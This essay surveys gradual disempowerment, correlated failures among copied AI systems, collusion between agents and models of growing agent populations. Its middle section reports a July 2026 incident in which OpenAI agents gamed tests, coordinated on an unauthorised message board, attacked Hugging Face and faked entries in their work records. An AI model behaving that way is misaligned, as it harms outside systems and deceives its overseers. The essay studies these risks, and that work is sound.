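Christiano's defence of the aligned firm covers its shareholders, but someone who owns no shares and has lost their job needs some other claim on what the firm produces. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that many such claims have lasted because powerful institutions needed ordinary people.

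Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate choice, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI replaces human work, that dependence disappears, and deliberate choices also lose force. A strike, for instance, achieves little against a company that does not need the strikers.

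*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of society without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by AI systems, since each system may do what its user asked. The paper distinguishes a relative loss, in which people live well but control a shrinking part of society, from an absolute loss, in which they can no longer secure food, shelter or basic freedoms.

### Wages and property

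In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60% of national income, and consumers' purchases make up about 70%. Companies pay people, who then pay companies for what they want. When AI does the work, less of the money reaches people, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to speed up the replacement of human workers by AI. A company needs only computing power to copy an AI worker, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws for people but face few comparable rules for AI. Students and companies may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to learn it, which makes people easier to replace once AI does.

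A relative loss could look like prosperity. Suppose households spend 70 units in an economy of 100, and later spend 140 in an economy of 1,400. They buy twice as much as before, but the share of the economy that serves them has fallen from 70% to 10%. The loss becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then bid up the price of land and energy beyond what people can afford.

One reply is that people who lose their jobs would still own property. They could live on shares, pensions or a basic income, and Christiano noted that taxes already move far more money from high savers to low savers than the differences in his example. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owners can lose relative influence when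 an economy changes quickly, but weaker evidence that they can lose in absolute terms, because the aristocracy as a class still had enough to eat.

### Culture without human carriers

Some ideas, habits and stories spread because they help the people who hold them. Others do harm, but very harmful ones have tended to destroy the communities that held them, or to leave those communities too weak to compete with others. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a crude limit on how destructive a culture can become. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread even while the people who held it suffered.

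An early example of an idea spreading through AI systems is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Developers noticed this and now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

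AI could also speed up cultural change, leaving less time to learn which ideas are dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible relative loss of human influence to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. These cultures have new tools and audiences and produce remarkable art, but they have little influence on the states around them.

It is hard to say what counts as a loss here, because culture both reflects and shapes what people want. A person who prefers an AI companion may have chosen it freely, or may want it because a company spent years learning how to make it appealing. Either explanation could apply to the users who demanded GPT-4o back.

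### Taxes, soldiers and votes

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights, even under some autocrats. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, governments that needed educated workers invested in schooling, which helped lead to democracy about two generations later. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way.

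Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. AI systems that obeyed every order would remove this check, so intent alignment could make the problem worse if it meant obeying whoever was in charge. The same systems could help a government predict protests and stop them before they grew.

Citizens would still have votes, however, and could remove a government that didn't need their taxes. Shulman's reply to Critch, that governments have legal authority over companies and the physical power to enforce it, also applies. Norway has remained a democracy since it discovered oil, but its government still taxes its citizens and depends on them to run the country, so it does not show what happens when a state needs people for almost nothing.

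Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep voting but to have less influence over government. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. This would weaken voters' influence only if the advice served interests other than the voters' own. An AI system that explained the choices honestly and clearly could give voters more influence.

### When one remedy weakens another

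Institutions can correct each other, as when a government regulates a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harm can spread through the same connections. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes.

Remedies can also move a problem elsewhere. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but it gives the government more power over citizens, because they now depend on it for income and it no longer depends on their taxes. Giving voters more control over the government could restore the balance, but would also make the government more vulnerable to whoever shapes what voters believe.

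Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. They suggest limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to delay disempowerment at best, because each one costs companies some profit and so gives them a reason to get around it.

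They also report that Critch had become more pessimistic by 2024, when he estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control after artificial general intelligence arrived, and die out as a result. Like his 2021 figures, this is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat society as far too passive. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out organised opposition, conflict between groups, and people's habit of resisting when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

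This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They argue that as people lost economic, cultural and political influence, their opposition would become less effective. But they do not estimate how quickly this would happen, and the outcome depends on it.

A toy model shows why. Let h be the influence people still have, starting at 100. Each year automation removes 3 points, and opposition wins back a tenth of everything lost so far:

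h<sub>next</sub> = h − 3 + 0.1(100 − h)

Influence falls to 70 and stays there, because at that level opposition wins back 3 points a year. Now suppose that opposition weakens as people lose influence:

h<sub>next</sub> = h − 3 + 0.1(100 − h)(h/100)

Opposition can now win back at most 2.5 points a year, so influence falls to zero in about a century. For nearly 40 of those years it stays between 60 and 40 points, falling so slowly that people might think it had stabilised. If automation removed only 2 points a year, influence would settle at about 72, even with the weaker opposition.

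The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides would have to measure. Opposition could stop the decline, as Jedlička argues, but it could also come too late, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, and he does not claim that resistance would go smoothly.

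### What would count as early evidence

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns one version of gradual disempowerment into a flowchart. More capable AI leads to wider use, which pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. The chart helps show where governments could step in, for instance by ensuring people's needs are met after they lose their jobs. It is qualitative, so governments cannot use it to estimate how quickly one step would follow another.

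Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure in each domain. The table pairs some of them with reasons why a change might be harmless.

| Domain | Proposed indicators | Why a change might be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income; AI's share of output; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | People may receive the income through shares or benefits |
| Culture | Share of popular works made mainly by AI; number and depth of relationships with AI | People may still choose and direct what AI makes |
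| State | Complexity of laws; use of AI in courts, policy and security; how well democratic processes still influence outcomes | Laws may grow complex for other reasons |

The best-known indicator, labour's share of income, gives no clear warning, because it could be stable now and still collapse later. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. They also include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over more and more tasks. In the model, wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, then collapse before AI can do everything.

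The evidence is better for the early steps. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already lobby against some regulation and that countries compete to lead in AI. There is also evidence of correction, such as the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these examples shows that people have lost the ability to change course.

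A failed attempt to return work from AI to people would be a more telling sign. A government might vote to have human officials decide benefit claims again, then find that nobody could still do the work or that it would cost too much. Officials could test for this in advance by switching off an AI system for a day and measuring how much of the service people could keep running. If that share fell each year in many services, and attempts to reverse the trend kept failing, the case for gradual disempowerment would be much stronger.

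## What changes when many AI agents interact or multiply

A public service could keep a second AI system in reserve in case the first one fails. But if both are copies of the same model, they will often fail on the same cases, and the reserve won't help with those.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose three AI reviewers check a company's code, and each misses 10% of the faults. If they miss faults independently, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If they are identical copies that always miss the same faults, one in ten gets past them, and the company pays for the second and third reviewers without catching any more faults.

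Most real groups would probably fall in between and share some blind spots, as the sandbox economy's layers of defence might. Adding reviewers with the same blind spots would not help. Testing any one reviewer would give the same 10% in every case, so the company has to measure how often its reviewers miss the same faults.

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm or similar ones. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, all ten will reject the applicant about once in ten million cases. If they all use the same model, all ten will reject the applicant in one case in five. Good applicants get two wrongful rejections on average either way, but under a monoculture a fifth of them get all the rejections.

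Monoculture can also make accidents rarer but much larger. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year that their purchasing agent will fail badly. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have a failure each year, and an insurer can plan for that. If all 1,000 use the same agent and it fails everywhere at once, there are no failures in about 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 companies have one in the remaining year.

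Hammond and colleagues give a strong economic reason to expect this kind of sameness. Developers can easily duplicate software, so they can spread the huge cost of training a leading model over millions of instances. Sameness can also weaken oversight. Bisconti and colleagues warn that AI supervisors built like the agents they watch may inherit the agents' biases, and that several such supervisors may simply agree with each other. They recommend different kinds of evidence and dividing authority among supervisors, but they have not tested how well this works.

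Correlated failure starts with a flaw in an individual system, since perfect reviewers would miss nothing. The number of copies determines how many people the flaw affects at once and whether a backup helps. This can change what a company should buy. Suppose it keeps one of the three identical reviewers and replaces the other two with worse ones, which each miss 20% of faults but for unrelated reasons. The share of faults that all three miss falls from one in ten to one in 250, but a company that compared reviewers one at a time would not have chosen the worse ones.

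### Failures of interaction

Copies can fail together without communicating. Other failures happen only when agents affect each other. Hammond and colleagues sort these into three types according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two agents at one company each order the same part because neither knows about the other's order |
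| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two companies' agents hoard different scarce parts, and both companies' factories stop |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Two sellers' agents avoid each other's customers and keep prices high |

They also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other, and the difficulty of making promises that others will believe.

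Experiments have produced some of these failures. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which language models ran competing firms and chose how much to produce. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they learned to divide the market, which left them better off than if they had competed.

Two firms can earn more by dividing products between them than by competing. Suppose both firms can make two products at no cost, and the price of each product starts at $120 and falls by $1 for every unit sold. If the firms compete in both products, each sells 40 units of each at $40 and earns $3,200. If each firm takes one product, it sells 60 units at $60 and earns $3,600. Customers then pay 50% more per unit and get 60 units of each product instead of 80.

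When an agent told only to maximise profit colludes with others, the firm gets what it asked for and customers bear the cost. The collusion is hard to call a fault in the agent unless the firm also wanted it to compete. Pierucci and colleagues add that prompts telling agents not to collude may not work when collusion is profitable, whereas outside rules enforced during trading can reduce it. A regulator might therefore achieve more by changing the market than by asking each firm to write a better prompt.

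*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a study in which Nakamura and colleagues gave a group of agents a shared objective and let them talk privately. Although nobody had told the agents to collude, private talk could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, which made the group perform worse. But agents that discussed collusion did not always go through with it, so a researcher who read only their messages would overestimate how much they colluded.

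In another study that Großmann describes, Bajaj and colleagues kept the models and prompts the same and changed only the order in which agents took part in a group decision. This could change the decision substantially. Nobody could have predicted the group's decision by testing each agent separately.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the largest real case so far, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

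On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. One found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board.

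By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they did not need to steal them. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by the wrong method, and they sought data held by Hugging Face that might show them how to fool it. According to OpenAI, its scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

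The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all small tests. When agents explained their motive in their written reasoning, it was always to fool the scorer rather than people.

The agents on the board developed a rough division of labour. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. When one agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it, another pressed it to keep its word because the results would "save hundreds".

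The group was far from perfectly organised. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop. Some refused to take part, and one wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

### Individual faults and group effects

OpenAI identified four patterns of bad behaviour behind the attack: cheating to get a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The first two can occur in an agent that works alone. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common during the run. Closer monitoring could therefore have revealed them before July.

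Running many copies makes it likely that a rare fault will appear somewhere. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a test with 20,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of at least one doing so. How often a fault appears also depends on the conditions under which each agent runs. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during these tasks could fall by more than a factor of 100 when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

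Repeated individual faults do not explain everything, though, because once one agent had posted a discovery, hundreds of others could use it. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent, even with a very long time to work, would probably not have achieved several of the things the group did. This is a judgement, because nobody ran the comparison. A laboratory could test it by running the same agents in a sealed environment with the same total computing power, once with a shared channel and once without.

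The agents also influenced each other's decisions. One paused after recognising that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A lone agent could not have made that mistake, but a tester could still check one for the same weakness by sending it messages from an invented colleague. OpenAI is also addressing the problem in individual models, by training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

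The incident suggests that communication makes misaligned agents more capable and draws in others that might otherwise have stopped. It is poor evidence that well-aligned agents can form a dangerous group, because many of these agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board.

The investigation itself ran into the problem of similar systems overseeing each other. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to study, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Their account of the agents' motives is probably more vulnerable to this bias than their count of the messages.

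### When a population can keep growing

OpenAI had started every agent that took part in the attack. The agents recruited each other but did not launch new ones, and activity fell sharply on 12 July after many of their runs had ended. *Ecology of AI Agents*, by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, examines when a population of misaligned agents could replace its losses and keep growing.

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a member of the population is an active AI system that can help add more members. A copied file of weights does not count until someone or something runs it. An existing agent counts when it joins the group, so by this definition the agents on the message board were a growing population for several days.

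Suppose first that N agents work independently. Each tries to add new agents and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and over the same period, of length τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its members because they run out of money or somebody shuts them down. The population then changes at the rate

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

If κ is 1 and μ is 20%, the population grows only if each agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. With a success rate of 10%, 100 agents add 10 and lose 20, while 1,000 agents add 100 and lose 200. Both groups shrink by 10%, so the starting number doesn't affect the rate of decline.

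Now suppose that all the agents work on one joint attempt, and that larger groups are more likely to succeed. The chance of success becomes p(N), which depends on the size of the group:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The group grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. A small group can therefore die out while a large group of identical agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

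To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka picture the attempt as a search through branching possibilities, which the agents divide among themselves. They assume that every proportional increase in the size of the group removes the same proportion of the remaining failures:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>ref</sub>)(N/N<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

Here p<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate that testers have measured in a group of N<sub>ref</sub> agents, and β expresses how much the agents gain from collaboration. The group starts to grow at

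N<sub>crit</sub> = N<sub>ref</sub>[(1 − p<sub>ref</sub>)/(1 − μ/κ)]<sup>1/β</sup>

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, but the population needs a rate of 20% to grow. With β at 0.035, doubling the group to 32 raises the success rate only to about 12%. The laboratory might reasonably conclude that the agents are far from dangerous, but the population would grow if it started with more than about 463 agents.

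That number is extremely sensitive to its inputs. The table changes one input at a time and keeps κ at 1.

| Change to the example | Number of agents needed for growth |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Gain from collaboration (β) is twice as large | 86 |
| Gain from collaboration (β) is half as large | About 13,400 |
| Sixteen agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Losses are 30% instead of 20% | About 21,000 |

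The thresholds for half and double the original β differ by a factor of more than 150, so a laboratory would have to measure β very accurately before it could call any number of agents safe. The last row is more encouraging, because the threshold would rise about 45-fold if defenders removed 30% of the agents in each period instead of 20%. Better models would lower it again, so Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to repeat the estimate for each new generation.

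### The assumptions behind the threshold

The most important assumption is that one joint success lets every member of the group add κ new agents. This could be true if the agents found an opening that all of them could use at the same time. But suppose a success makes room for a fixed number of new agents, such as 100, whatever the group's size. With the example's other figures, 16 agents would add 10 on average and lose about 3, while 500 agents would add about 20 and lose 100. Small groups would grow, large ones would shrink, and the population would settle at about 73. Collaboration would still help, but there would be no threshold for takeoff.

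The model also assumes that larger groups do not lose a larger share of their members. In the example, a group of 1,000 succeeds only about 22% of the time, so it would shrink if its size attracted enough attention to raise its losses from 20% to 23%. Crawley and Tanaka mention this possibility, and also that agents could run short of computing power or spend too much time coordinating.

The equation describes the average population, which can be misleading when all the agents depend on one joint attempt. Suppose a group of 500 agents has a 20% chance of success. Success adds 500 agents, and 100 are lost either way, so the group ends with either 900 or 400. The average is still 500, but four in five such groups shrink. If the chance of success stayed at 20% for ten rounds, about two-thirds of the groups would end up smaller than they began. A group just above the threshold would therefore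 be more likely to decline than to take off, at least for a while, though a laboratory could still see one take off by chance.

Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that they have not shown whether any current population is near a threshold. They based the shape of p(N) on related evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that agents completed more steps of a cyberattack when they could produce more text, with each doubling adding roughly the same number of steps. But giving one agent longer to work is different from adding another agent. A study by Zhan and colleagues is more closely related because it found a similar pattern as the number of agents rose to 1,024, though the agents' task was to reproduce software.

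The institute's RepliBench tests measure replication more directly. Tests of this kind measure whether a newly started system can repeat the whole task itself, which a growing population would need. A high score would show that agents have the necessary skills under test conditions, but not how much unprotected computing power they could find elsewhere or how quickly defenders would shut them down, the conditions that determine κ and μ.

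OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. A laboratory that relied on those smaller tests would have to guess what larger groups would do. The guess matters only if some of the agents would try to spread without permission. Crawley and Tanaka's model assumes agents that do, so it explains how a fault in individual agents could become much more dangerous when there are many of them, but not where the fault comes from.

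### Can aligned agents form a misaligned group?

Großmann argues that safety does not carry over from individual agents to groups, and he cites four experiments in support, including the two on private talk and speaking order. He admits that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This is a serious gap, because the groups could have behaved badly simply because their members were already slightly misaligned.

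In one of the other two experiments, De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. Agents that tended to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion, so a group can abandon what its members would have said alone. But an agent's default opinion may be wrong, and dropping a sound opinion under pressure is a weakness of the individual agent.

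Shen and colleagues built organisations from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a set of written principles, and compared them with single agents. The organisations did better on business goals but worse on ethical criteria. This comes closer to supporting Großmann's claim, because the same kind of model behaved differently in a group. However, training a model to follow principles does not guarantee that it will, so the organisations may have either created a new problem or given an existing weakness more opportunities to appear.

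The word "misaligned" is also difficult to apply. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, because people could then explain any failure that way after the fact, and the same warning applies to groups. The firms that divided the market between them served their owners well and their customers badly, so anyone who calls the group misaligned has to specify whose wishes count before looking at the results.

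A group can fail even when every member behaves sensibly. Suppose agents decide one after another whether a supplier is sound. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agents agree, the third should copy them even when its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent should do the same, even if the first two were wrong. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process restarts with the next two.

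An agent that copies like this is more likely to be right than one that relies on its own evidence. But there is about a 16% chance that two wrong decisions will start the copying, and then every later agent will be wrong, no matter how many there are. If 1,000 agents had each voted on their own evidence, the majority would almost certainly have been right. None of the agents has a bad goal or ignores its instructions, so the failure comes from the order of decisions and what each agent can see. Still, making a shared mistake is very different from pursuing a shared bad goal.

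Researchers could test for this effect in real models by changing what the agents see. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which they varied the number of likes shown on each story in a simulated news feed and the story's position. If agents choose the same stories only when they can see likes, seeing each other's choices is part of the cause. If they choose the same stories without seeing likes, they probably just have the same preferences, as copies of one model might.

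A good test of Großmann's claim would add two steps. Researchers would first put each agent alone in the situations the group will face, then repeat them with scripted messages from fake colleagues, including bad advice and pressure to conform. Agents that failed either step would have an individual fault. If the agents passed both and the group still did something its operators had ruled out in advance, the claim would have real support.

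The nearest existing result may be one that Pierucci and colleagues cite, in which groups of language models developed shared conventions and a collective bias that the models did not show in isolation. This is good evidence that interaction can produce a bias, but not that the bias would do harm or that a test with scripted colleagues would have missed it.

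## Whether single-agent work really missed these risks

A test that sends one agent messages from fake colleagues uses a single agent to study a danger that appears in groups. Because the two kinds of work overlap in this way, it is hard to say who overlooked what. Hammond and colleagues think researchers have underappreciated risks from many interacting systems. This could mean that nobody had seen the risks, or that people had described them and then mostly studied something else.

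### What Bostrom had already written

Nick Bostrom wrote about competition between digital minds before he wrote his best-known work on single agents. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, published eight years before *The Superintelligent Will*, he argued that uncontrolled evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about.

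He described two ways this might happen, neither of which requires any mind to want the outcome. Digital minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, much as companies outsource their payroll, until what remained was efficient but perhaps not conscious. Or minds that worked without pause might outcompete minds that spent time on friendship, art and play.

Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dominant AI or even a moral code that everyone enforced. A singleton could change which traits help a mind spread, but a country that restrained only its own digital minds would lose ground to the others.

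Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), where one of the fifteen chapters covers futures with many powerful AIs. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s because cars and tractors did their work more cheaply. Digital workers would also compete with their own copies. If one earned $5 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, owners would keep copying it until earnings fell to about $1. A digital worker that spent a tenth of its time on something it enjoyed would then earn 90 cents an hour, and its owner would lose money by running it.

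In the extreme case, Bostrom imagined a rich and intricate civilisation with no conscious beings in it, "a Disneyland with no children". In *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), Scott Alexander agreed that such competition would strip away love, family, art and hobbies, and thought that many possible futures would end that way. But he thought it more likely that a single system would take charge.

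The expectation that one AI will win probably explains much of the later focus on single agents. Someone who expects this has good reason to study that AI's goals, even after reading a chapter on competition. Bostrom's worry about populations may also have been one reason to concentrate on a single agent, because his remedy was a singleton, which is only as good as whoever or whatever runs it.

The general mechanism was therefore already known, but Bostrom did not describe its ordinary commercial form, in which managers renew agents that keep no records and busy reviewers approve code they have hardly read. He wrote about advanced minds competing to survive, whereas these cases involve present-day products and the people who buy them.

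Critch argued that robust agent-agnostic processes needed more research attention, but he did not claim to have discovered them. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*, a notice for a discussion of his 2021 post, quotes him as calling wars and economies relatively "obvious" examples. Others were writing on the subject too. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a list of forum posts about futures that no single AI controls, includes one from 2020 by Jesse Clifton and one from 2022 by Akbir Khan titled *Why multi-agent safety is important*. Readers gave those two posts 21 and 10 points, compared with 287 for Critch's.

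### Eighty company papers

The best early count of research by subject comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, putting each in the one category that fitted it best.

| Subject | Papers |
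|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models built for study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
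| Controlling AIs that might be misaligned | 0 |

The zero for multi-agent safety is weaker support for the charge of neglect than it looks, because the companies had also published nothing on controlling a possibly misaligned AI, a central single-agent problem. They had mostly written about subjects that also improved their products, such as human feedback, which makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer.

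The zero is also partly a result of how the search was done. Delaney and colleagues looked through the companies' websites and then searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They acknowledge that this method leaves out relevant work at DeepMind. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents. Researchers there were studying how agents interact, but often didn't call it safety.

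The automated data also missed papers on other subjects. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), the researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that it missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. If the search had missed half of all papers at random, it would have had only about a 6% chance of missing all four multi-agent papers. But a search for safety terms is most likely to miss papers that use the vocabulary of another field, as many papers on groups of agents do.

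The number of papers is a rough measure of effort. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that more than 100 people worked full-time on evaluating AI systems, while the table lists only nine papers on the subject. The figures are compatible because the estimate covers the whole field and the table covers three companies, but a funder would get quite different impressions from them.

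Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to gain little further incentive to study multi-agent safety, and thought the subject might progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. Company researchers have since taken it up to some extent. Tomašev, the lead author of the patchwork AGI paper, works at Google DeepMind. OpenAI had to investigate how its own agents organised the attack on Hugging Face, an accident that gave it an incentive Delaney and colleagues had not allowed for.

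### Forty benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer count, covering 40 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine were mainly about multi-agent risks, the most for any kind of risk. Seven were mainly about memory, six about privacy, and six about autonomy and control, a category which includes the classic single-agent worries, such as scheming and resistance to shutdown.

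Eight of the nine multi-agent benchmarks date from 2025 or 2026, after the period that Delaney and colleagues covered. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Delaney and colleagues counted papers by three companies, while the benchmark count includes tests by anyone. Still, it would be hard to argue in 2026 that nobody tests groups of agents. Interest in the social version of the problem has also grown. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, convened a workshop in July 2025 on what a stable civilisation might look like after artificial general intelligence.

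Whether the multi-agent category is the largest depends on how one sorts the benchmarks. Li and colleagues also sorted them by where the pressure to misbehave comes from. It comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions, in 13 benchmarks, from the incentives of the task in eight, from the agent's own tendencies in six, from a user with a harmful request in four, and from other agents in nine. So 31 of the 40 mainly test something other than how agents affect each other.

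Some of the nine show why it matters to test agents as a group. According to Li and colleagues, attacks on a coding task in one benchmark succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against several agents under a central coordinator. In another, which measured leaks of private data, checking only a group's final output missed 41.7% of the leaks, because agents also leaked data in messages to each other.

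But many of the nine start with an agent that researchers have corrupted or attacked, then measure how far the damage spreads. Those would not meet the condition that every system does what its operator intends. The MAGPIE benchmark has no attacker, but in it Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working with other agents, leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information it held. It had clear instructions not to, so a single-agent researcher would also call it faulty.

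All nine run in closed test environments with a limited set of tools, and none tests how one agent's failure cascades through others. As Li and colleagues describe them, none tracks which agents buyers keep or drop either. Since 2024, researchers have given a good deal of attention to interaction between agents but very little to selection among products.

The benchmark count also has weaknesses. The first author did the initial coding alone. Three AI models then checked it for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this is no substitute for a second human coder. A benchmark can also exist without giving reliable results. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks, the safety rankings agreed about as well as random ones. Even with two benchmarks that both test resistance to hidden instructions, GPT-5.4 failed every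 case on one and none on the other.

That result helps defenders of the single-agent view, since researchers still have much work to do on single agents. They cannot yet say which of two agents is safer, and no benchmark focuses on whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request, or whether one invented fact leads it to take a series of wrong actions.

### Where another researcher would help most

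Rohin Shah argued for working on single agents. He compared Critch's production web with a similar story that Christiano wrote about misaligned AI. In his view, both stories involved a failure of coordination between people and a failure of intent alignment, and largely fixing either failure would make both stories implausible. His best guess was that, other things being equal, technical researchers would do more good by working on intent alignment, but he thought the difference was minor and that a researcher's own interest in a topic mattered more.

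If a catastrophe requires both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and the two are independent, halving the chance of either one halves the risk. With a 40% chance of an alignment failure and a 50% chance of a coordination failure, for example, the risk is 20%, and halving either chance lowers it to 10%. Shah's preference must therefore depend on which failure technical researchers are better able to reduce. That is plausibly alignment failure, because diplomats and legislators are better placed than programmers to arrange a treaty.

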